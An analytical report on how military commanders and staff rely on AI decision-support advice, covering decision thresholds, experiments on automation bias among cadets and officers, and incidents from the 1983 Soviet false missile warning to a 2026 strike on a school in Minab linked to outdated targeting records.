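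Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also worry that a system's design can hide political and ethical choices. The cost formula shows how this can happen. If an engineer sets software to flag any vehicle with at least a 75% chance of being hostile, and the staff treat a flag as grounds to strike, the engineer has in effect decided, perhaps without the commander's knowledge, that a wrongful strike is only three times as bad as a missed target.

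Responsibility is separate from accuracy. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to decide and to lead. A commander can keep all three and still accept the machine's estimate of whether a vehicle is a tank, much as commanders accept a weather forecast. The commander still decides what to do about the tank and how much risk to civilians is tolerable.

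In March 2026 Admiral Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). But the final decision may not cover much. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* points out that these systems shape the choices before a person sees them. A commander who picks one of three plans on a screen, for example, has not considered the ones the software discarded.

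A third position is that commanders should sometimes follow plans they cannot understand. Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that the more original a machine's strategy is, the harder it will be for people to grasp. They cite a move by the program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake but which proved pivotal. They also cite General Grant's plan in 1863 to leave his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. General Sherman expected disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. An army that insists on a convincing explanation might reject its best plans, and even a convincing explanation might be made up.

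The examples are less helpful to a commander than they seem. AlphaGo practised a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, so its builders could measure its strength before anyone trusted a strange move. Sherman knew Grant and could question him. People remember Vicksburg because the plan worked, and have forgotten many reckless plans that failed. A brilliant plan and a software error may look equally odd to a staff, and without a track record for the system, nobody can say which is more common.

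Hill and Blair propose cross-checking AI recommendations instead of relying on explanations of them. Artillery units fire only when separately calculated firing data match, and an army could require several independently built AI systems to reach similar recommendations. If the systems disagreed, a human would step in. The comparison is imperfect because an enemy's reaction is far harder to calculate than a shell's flight.

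The systems may not be independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some answers may have been in the training data, which makes the exact figures uncertain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve. Purpose-built military systems with different training data might do better, but someone would have to test this. Until then, agreement between systems is weak evidence that a plan is sound, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

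A commander can often test a recommendation before accepting or rejecting it. If the first day of a strange plan only involves moving fuel and scouts into positions that would also suit an ordinary plan, the force can make those moves and see whether the enemy reacts as the software predicted.

### Questions a commander can ask in minutes

Few commanders will multiply odds during a battle, but they can ask for the facts used in the calculation. Some of these questions follow from CSET's advice to check what a system is for and whether current conditions match its training. The answers should already exist if analysts have followed professional standards. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law, says such analysts should be able to state the uncertainties and possible alternative explanations.

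- Did anyone build and test the system for this task? If not, the staff's view should normally come first.
- How often has it been right here, in this weather and against this enemy? "We don't know" means that nobody can say whether this is the 90% machine or the 70% one.
- How old is the newest piece of evidence, and what has changed since?
- Did the staff reach their view before seeing the machine's, and from a different source? If not, the commander has one opinion and should not count the agreement as confirmation.
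- If the staff disagree, what do they know that the machine does not? An officer who can name a fact deserves more weight than one who has only a bad feeling.
- What else could explain what the sensors show?
- Which mistake would be worse, and roughly how many times worse? Three times means a threshold of 75%, nine times 90% and 99 times 99%.
- What could we learn in the next ten minutes, and what would waiting cost? If the probability is below the threshold, the commander should not be striking yet anyway.

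## Experiments on how soldiers and officers use machine advice

Commanders can calculate when they should follow a machine, but this does not predict what people do when a machine contradicts them. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as a shortcut people take instead of searching carefully for information. Much of the later research was on pilots. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether soldiers and officers behave the same way.

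### Four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person who receives it can follow or reject it. Kahn and colleagues name the four combinations roughly as follows.

| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Measuring only how often a staff follows wrong recommendations can be misleading, because a staff that rejected every recommendation would never make that error. Measuring only algorithm aversion has the same problem, since a staff that accepted every recommendation would show none.

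The person's initial judgment also matters. If an analyst has already identified an aircraft as friendly and the machine agrees, the analyst does not have to decide whether to accept the advice. The most informative cases are those where the advice contradicts the person's first answer.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course at the US Military Academy at West Point to complete a survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The 236 who finished it took a median of 12 minutes. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same survey in 2022, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger.

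Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. A guide showed three features to look for: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants did ten test rounds. They had ten seconds to answer in the five easier rounds and seven seconds in the five harder ones, where one feature was completely hidden.

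After each answer, most participants saw a line of text stating that an adviser had identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

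The main results for wrong and right advice come from the easier rounds with an AI adviser, because participants could check that advice by looking at the picture. The last two rows of the table also cover human advisers.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
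| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's, possibly because of their military education and exposure to AI. The first conclusion has some support, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

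The figure of 3.9%, or 20 cases in 516 trials, understates how common the error was. The 516 trials must include nearly all those with AI advice, right or wrong, because 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would produce about 524. Only about half of the 516 gave cadets a chance to follow wrong advice. The estimate of 8.3% uses only trials with wrong advice, so it is the better guide to what happens when the machine errs. Its margin of error runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

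The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret because Kahn and colleagues counted cadets as following advice only if they switched to it. If about 258 of the 516 trials had right advice, the 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets rejected it 89% of the time. But in many of these trials, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, about 199 of the 258 would have needed no change. In the other 59 or so, cadets would have switched to the right answer about half the time.

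This calculation is rough because the test rounds were harder than the practice rounds, but it casts doubt on the finding that people were far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. It also means that the similar figures of 44.4% and 45.1% do not show that the two groups were equally willing to accept right advice, because a group with more right first answers has fewer mistakes to correct.

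People who kept a wrong first answer may have distrusted the machine, or they may have been confident in their own answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these two explanations.

### Why the cadets did better

The cadets may have done better because they were more skilled at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, and guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time, which suggests that many of them had not learned to tell the aircraft apart. People who cannot judge for themselves have more reason to accept advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the cadets still did better. However, five practice rounds measure skill only crudely, so the adjustment may have missed part of the difference.

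Knowledge of AI seems a weak explanation. Cadets scored 0.41 on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience that runs from 0 to 1, and the public scored 0.25, but neither this score nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice after adjustment for the other factors. Being a cadet did predict it, but that could reflect many things, including military training, ability, or a willingness to take the survey seriously.

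The cadets and the public also took the survey three years apart, and AI tools became much more familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this should not affect how well people recognise aircraft. It could still affect how they react to an adviser called an "AI algorithm". The cadets were students at one American academy, while the public came from nine countries.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* overstates the evidence, because the experiment did not compare cadets before and after training, or trained cadets with untrained ones. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told the outlet that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

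Encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and whether it was human or machine made little difference (6.1% against 6.5%). The public hardly distinguished between a tested adviser and an untested one. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice those in this comparison, and the paper does not explain the gap.

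The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so an adviser described as "well tested" was wrong as often as an untested one. Cadets who relied on it more because of this description gained nothing. In a headquarters, relying more on systems described as well tested would help if the descriptions were accurate, but a supplier could exploit this habit by exaggerating its tests.

An adviser that is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than a coin toss. A cadet who was right 77% of the time would have done best to ignore it. Participants could not have known this because they got no feedback after the practice rounds. The experiment can therefore show how people react to advice from an unfamiliar source, but not whether their trust would come to match a system's record.

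### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger experiment on 9,000 adults in the same nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used that experiment to test whether people who know a little about AI rely on it more than those who know nothing or a lot. Their idea draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

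The results roughly followed the predicted curve. People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. The rise was largest for familiarity with AI, measured by questions such as whether people had heard of it or followed news about it. As familiarity increased, the chance rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

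Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias and the later fall as more appropriate reliance. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so someone who switches 25% of the time may be following more good advice as well as more bad advice. They also did not measure whether people overestimated their own knowledge of AI, so overconfidence is only a possible explanation of the curve.

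The fall in switching at the highest background scores is less certain than the rise at lower ones. In the statistical model, the tendency to switch depends on 1.289 times the background score minus 1.547 times its square. If the switching rate is 20% at a score of 0, the formula gives 16% only at a perfect score of 1, which nobody had. At 0.9, about the highest score in the sample, it gives about 19%. The evidence on expert knowledge is also thin, since only 25 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

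The position of the peak matters for the West Point result. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets, whose average score was 0.41, were further along the curve towards accurate calibration. In the raw averages, switching peaked at a score of about 0.2, so the cadets would be past the peak. The model's formula gives a peak at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, so they would be almost exactly on it. This comparison is approximate because the two surveys weighted the parts of the score slightly differently. Even so, the curve cannot explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often.

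Other factors had modest effects. Harder rounds raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and each extra right answer during practice lowered it by about one point. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate by less than two points. People switched most often for a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still being tested, they switched more often for the machine than for the human.

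Horowitz and Kahn argue that civilians are a reasonable substitute for soldiers here, because identifying aircraft with the help of a guide is a task for fairly junior personnel. They and Samotin later found a gap between the public and the cadets, which weakens that argument. Researchers can use results from civilians to decide what to test in an army, but should not use them to predict a trained crew's error rate.

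### Decisions to strike

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied decisions to approve an attack, a bigger step than labelling an aircraft, in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, they built a close replica of a military targeting decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their military sample was much larger than the one at West Point, and the replica made the task more realistic than showing a line of text beside a picture.

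In Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when an AI system did. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

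The result challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. The project description in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* had left open whether personnel would defer more to AI or to people. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Comparing two sources shows which one people prefer, but not whether they rely too much on either. Suppose personnel approved 80% of strikes proposed by people and 70% of those proposed by a machine. If only half the targets in each group were genuine, they would have approved too many of both. The preference for human advice would look like algorithm aversion, even though many personnel were following bad advice from the machine.

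A refusal to strike is also weaker evidence of distrust than a refusal to change a label. A wrongful strike can be much worse than a missed target, so a commander may be right to hold fire even when the machine is probably correct. Researchers should therefore not count every rejected recommendation as an error, even if the target later proves genuine. However, such caution does not explain why the same personnel approved more strikes on human advice, unless they thought the human advisers were more accurate or could be held responsible for a mistake.

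The Israeli result fits a pattern of people being more wary of machines when a mistake would do more harm. The West Point cadets, whose mistakes had no consequences, treated human and machine advisers almost alike. The comparison is weak evidence at most, because the groups also differed in nationality, experience and task.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by an Australian team including Boshuijzen-van Burken and Baker, describes experiments from 2024 in which participants chose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. In some scenes, the commercial system Athena AI marked objects already on the screen with labels such as "person" or "vehicle". In others, participants had no such help.

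The labels made no significant difference to the choices, at least in simple scenes where people felt confident about what they could see. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the worry about such systems is premature and some of the optimism unfounded. This seems right for a clear view of a person or a lorry, where the label adds little. But armies want the software mostly for pictures that are hard to interpret, where people are also least able to notice a wrong label. Horowitz and Kahn found more switching in harder rounds, which suggests that results from clear pictures will understate how much the labels influence people.

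### What war-college officers say they trust

Students at the US war colleges may soon be choosing a force's decision-support systems, well before cadets and junior soldiers do. The colleges teach experienced officers, some of whom will become generals and admirals. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. Nearly 100 gave usable responses, according to his article for the Modern War Institute. He describes them as a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach, and they do not represent the armed forces as a whole.

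Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people judge scenarios whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate each feature's effect separately. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI-enabled technology. The scenarios varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and independence from human control, and the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the main effects.

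| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

On the original scale, civilian deaths had an effect of about 1.2 points and precision about 0.4. It made no clear difference whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China, Russia or an ally had also adopted it. When Lushenko repeated a scenario to check the officers' consistency, their ratings agreed 87% of the time.

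The ratings give a fairly clear picture of what these officers want from the technology, but they don't show how they would treat its advice. The scenarios included the number of deaths and how much the technology had helped, which a commander cannot know when deciding whether to accept a recommendation. An officer who gives a low rating after reading about heavy civilian losses may be judging the outcome rather than predicting the system's reliability.

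The survey is also only indirect evidence about decision support. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about advice on strategy, but the officers rated technologies for strikes, surveillance, communications and protection. His article for the Modern War Institute describes the same survey as a study of trust in machines on the battlefield. He argues that attitudes are likely to carry over from one level of war to another, and proposes a more specific survey for researchers who disagree. But an officer could reasonably want human control over an armed drone and still accept a computer's forecast of fuel use.

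One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no accountable human. Most alarms from a system with that accuracy could still be wrong if few vehicles are hostile.

In a second experiment that month, Lushenko measured trust and support separately. He gave different groups of war-college officers scenarios in which AI was used for battlefield decisions or for strategy and was supervised by people or by machines. Another group received none of these details. Compared with that group, trust was 18.8% lower for strategy under machine supervision and 10.5% lower for strategy under human supervision (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*).

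Support for battlefield decisions supervised by machines was about 6.5% higher than in the comparison group, and officers supported the technology more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they would not choose. They might also think that an imperfect system is better than letting an enemy act faster. In either case, officers with low trust in a system may still use it.

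In November 2023 Lushenko gave the first survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the war-college officers did, and they were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. This appears to conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets, but the two studies asked for different things, and a person can accept a less accurate system in principle and still reject its wrong answer about a particular aircraft.

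The West Point cadets' opinions of AI also didn't match their behavior. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points. Among the public, those who agreed led by about 27 points. Yet the cadets were no less likely to change an answer for an AI adviser than for a human one. An army that surveyed its officers' opinions of AI would learn little about which recommendations they would follow.

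### Where survey experiments fall short

Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission. Participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers, and nobody had to watch for an aircraft that the software had failed to flag. A crew that relies on an automatic alarm could do well in this experiment and still miss an attack that the alarm failed to detect. To test for that, researchers would have to give people a screen to monitor, leave some threats unmarked and count how many of the unmarked threats they found.

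A brief survey also cannot reproduce the effect of using a reliable system for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct identifications in a row may stop checking. Ten rounds of advice are too few to form that habit, so the cadets' 8.3% could be too low for a crew that uses a reliable system every day. About half the advice in the experiment was also wrong, so the results don't show how often people catch rare errors.

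Experiments can recreate time pressure more easily than danger. The seven- and ten-second limits in the aircraft task forced people to answer quickly, but those people had only one picture to consider and nothing at stake. Lushenko notes that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. It is unclear whether the experiments therefore overstate or understate how often officers would accept machine advice, because a tired officer might accept it to save effort or reject it for lack of time to understand it.

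Earlier research suggests that danger can change what military personnel prefer. Lushenko cites work by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, which found that troops who coordinate air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. The research also concerned a choice of aircraft, and troops under fire may not feel the same way about software that helps them find the enemy.

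Research paid for by the military often tests civilians instead of soldiers. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, put 263 people without medical training through simulated emergencies as part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The participants decided how to treat casualties and then judged an AI's decisions. When the AI had made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high.

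People who are good at a task can reasonably trust a system that agrees with them, but these participants had no training in the task. If officers judge software the same way, they will trust it least when it contradicts them, which is when its advice could correct a mistake. They may also come to trust a system that shares their errors. Repeating the study with military medics, on cases where experts have established the right answer, would show whether experience reduces this effect.

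All these experiments recorded individuals' choices, but a recommendation in a headquarters usually passes through several people. One analyst's doubt might stop a bad target from being approved, or each person might assume that someone else has checked it. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams, in which researchers could also vary the procedures that set how much staff should trust the software.

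## Military incidents that turned on machine advice

Real incidents involve whole crews and headquarters, often in danger, but they are harder to interpret than experiments. Nobody controlled what the machine got wrong, and the investigators often belong to the same armed force as the people who made the mistake.

### A false missile warning in 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Warnings of four more launches soon followed. The system gave the warnings its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow that received them.

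Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. But Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he phoned army headquarters and reported that the system had malfunctioned.

He had several reasons. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and the system was new. Operators who watched for missiles by other means told him they saw none, although the rules required him to rely on the computer. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed so easily through 28 or 29 levels of checks. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

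Petrov said afterwards that he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. The evidence probably justified more confidence that it was false. If there was one chance in 10,000 of an American attack that night, and the new system raised a false alarm on one night in 100, an alarm would be genuine about 1% of the time. The chance would fall to about 0.01% if only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles and false alarms nearly always showed that few. These inputs are guesses, but they show how a low base rate can outweigh a high reliability grade.

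Much of the story comes from what Petrov remembered years later. He was also not the last safeguard, because his superiors could have waited for ground-based radars to confirm the launches.

### What Aegis displayed on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Later accounts often blame the error on the ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and weapons.

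The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reached a different conclusion. Aegis had recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew reported just before the captain, Will Rogers, fired.

| | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | Roughly 450 knots | About 380 knots |
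| Identification signal | A military code associated with F-14s | Only a code of the type that airliners use |

The report of a military code probably began with a real signal from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Flight 655 had taken off from there. The operator who checked its identity had set the equipment to listen at the airport's distance and did not adjust the setting as the airliner flew away.

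The altitude error is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Operators read it off a small numeric display and called it out. They had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty concluded that stress and expectation had led crew members to distort the data without realising it, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". The crew had heard that F-14s were at Bandar Abbas, and their ship was already in a gunfight with Iranian boats.

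The crew had ways to catch the mistake during the encounter, which lasted about seven minutes. An operator looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it. An officer said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. The ship also sent radio warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. The captain of the nearby frigate *Sides* judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

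Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Admiral William Crowe, then the highest-ranking US officer, agreed but thought the displays needed more work.

Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School offers another possible explanation for the altitude error. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474 and then switched to 4131, the number the *Sides* had assigned. The computers later reused 4474 for a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who then asked for the altitude of 4474 could have received the US aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. If this happened, the software contributed to the mistake even though its measurements were accurate.

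The tapes are better evidence than the inquiry's judgement of the captain, because the Navy was investigating its own officer. US officials also took years to admit that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system whose computers track and classify objects in the sky. Depending on its settings, it recommends firing or fires by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

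A battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado on 23 March as it returned from a mission, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew believed the screen, tried to get an identification signal, received none and fired in self-defence.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed in one mode, and the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check another. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace. They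 had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its path was changing.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how an officer ordered the launchers from standby to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate order to attack.

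The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, that batteries had too little information from other radars, and that crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view of the radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

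The board also credited Patriot with at least eight successes against the nine missiles. Crews who ignored all its warnings would have saved the two aircraft but left soldiers exposed to those missiles.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The school had told parents to collect their children because the war had begun. Many parents later said they were first notified half an hour or less before the strike, according to Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian casualties.

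Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The investigative group Bellingcat located video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the installation while smoke rose near the school. Weapons specialists also identified missile fragments from the scene as parts of a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

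Published death tolls differ. The table lists figures that Airwars collected, an early count from the US broadcaster NPR carried by Michigan Public (2026), and two UN figures from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

| Who gave the figure | Date in 2026 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | Early March | 168 |
| NPR | 12 March | At least 165 |
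| The prosecutor of Minab County | 9 April | 156, revised from 168 |
| A UN communication | July | At least 168, according to information it had received |
| The UN fact-finding mission | September | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars | October | 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children |

An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies, which may explain why some early counts were too high. The prosecutor's total covers 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars identified at least 157 victims by name. A figure close to 157 therefore has the best support, although higher figures still circulate.

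### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

Airwars cites a Reuters investigation that found the school's coloured walls were visible in satellite images by 2018 and that later images showed playground markings. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in an online business directory. An analyst with a current image and a few minutes to search the web would have had a good chance of discovering that the building was a school.

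US military records still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. People briefed on the first US inquiry told the New York Times that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, reports that nobody had copied the analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site into the official target database.

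The staff did have a more general warning. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026), a CNN article published in Egypt Independent, reports that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

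If comparing one target with recent images and public websites takes half an hour, checking all 1,000 targets from the first day would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. That is a lot of work for a staff preparing a war, but much less than planning and carrying out the attacks. The staff could also have started with the oldest records.

Bloomberg reported in September that the old record had reached Maven, the system that combines US targeting data. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site. They said some Central Command personnel had trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

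*Удар США по школе в Иране* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, reports that some of the staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. The expectation was understandable because Maven drew on more than 150 sources, but a system can combine that many sources without comparing their dates and contents. The 2019 note was also not in any of the records used to plan the strike.

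CNN and Bloomberg describe different mistakes. CNN reported that commanders knew much of the intelligence was old and accepted the risk, while Bloomberg reported that some of the staff assumed the software would find the old records for them. Both could be true of different people in the same headquarters, and a commander may ignore a warning more readily if the staff believe a later step will catch any errors. The difference matters for preventing another such strike, because a better on-screen warning would not help if commanders had already decided to ignore warnings.

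The attack also went ahead without an assessment of the site by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Калинин reports that the Pentagon had cut its teams for this work by about 90% and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. One person could not have examined 1,000 targets in any depth. Even a full team might have missed the school if it had used only the same database, but its members would have had a specific reason to look for civilians.

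### The dispute over the role of AI

In the first weeks after the strike on a school in Iran, US investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake. They thought it unlikely and suspected a common human error instead, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article in the Oman Observer. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

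Outdated records have caused such mistakes without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had been looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its old address.

Published accounts also differ on what the software did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts may describe the same process, because an officer who turns a point of interest into a target without further checks has treated it as a recommendation.

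Palantir, which supplies Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. Some of Bloomberg's sources may also have an interest in how blame is assigned, since military staff who relied on Maven could prefer to put part of it on the software.

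On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered the attack. The main question is whether the person making the decision relied entirely on a recommendation that nobody had checked, and Petraeus's assessment does not answer it.

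Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target is too narrow. The evidence so far supports that criticism. The false description was in US records before Maven used it, so the system probably did not introduce the error, but it may have made it more dangerous by quickly moving the record onto a list that the staff trusted. To find out, investigators would need to establish what the screen showed about the record's age, who opened the underlying file and how the staff would have checked the site without Maven.

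### Investigations and changes after Minab

Public information about the US investigation comes mainly from leaks and congressional hearings. By 11 March the military had opened a formal investigation, and a US official had told NPR that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. President Trump denied US responsibility and said Iran had probably hit the school.

On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a congressional committee that he and his staff had spent a weekend examining 39 incidents described in a New York Times article. He said only the one in Minab "correlated" with a US strike. Cooper did not accept responsibility for it, and he described the school as an active Revolutionary Guard base, although satellite images had shown it separated from the base for about ten years. He said the formal investigation was nearly finished.

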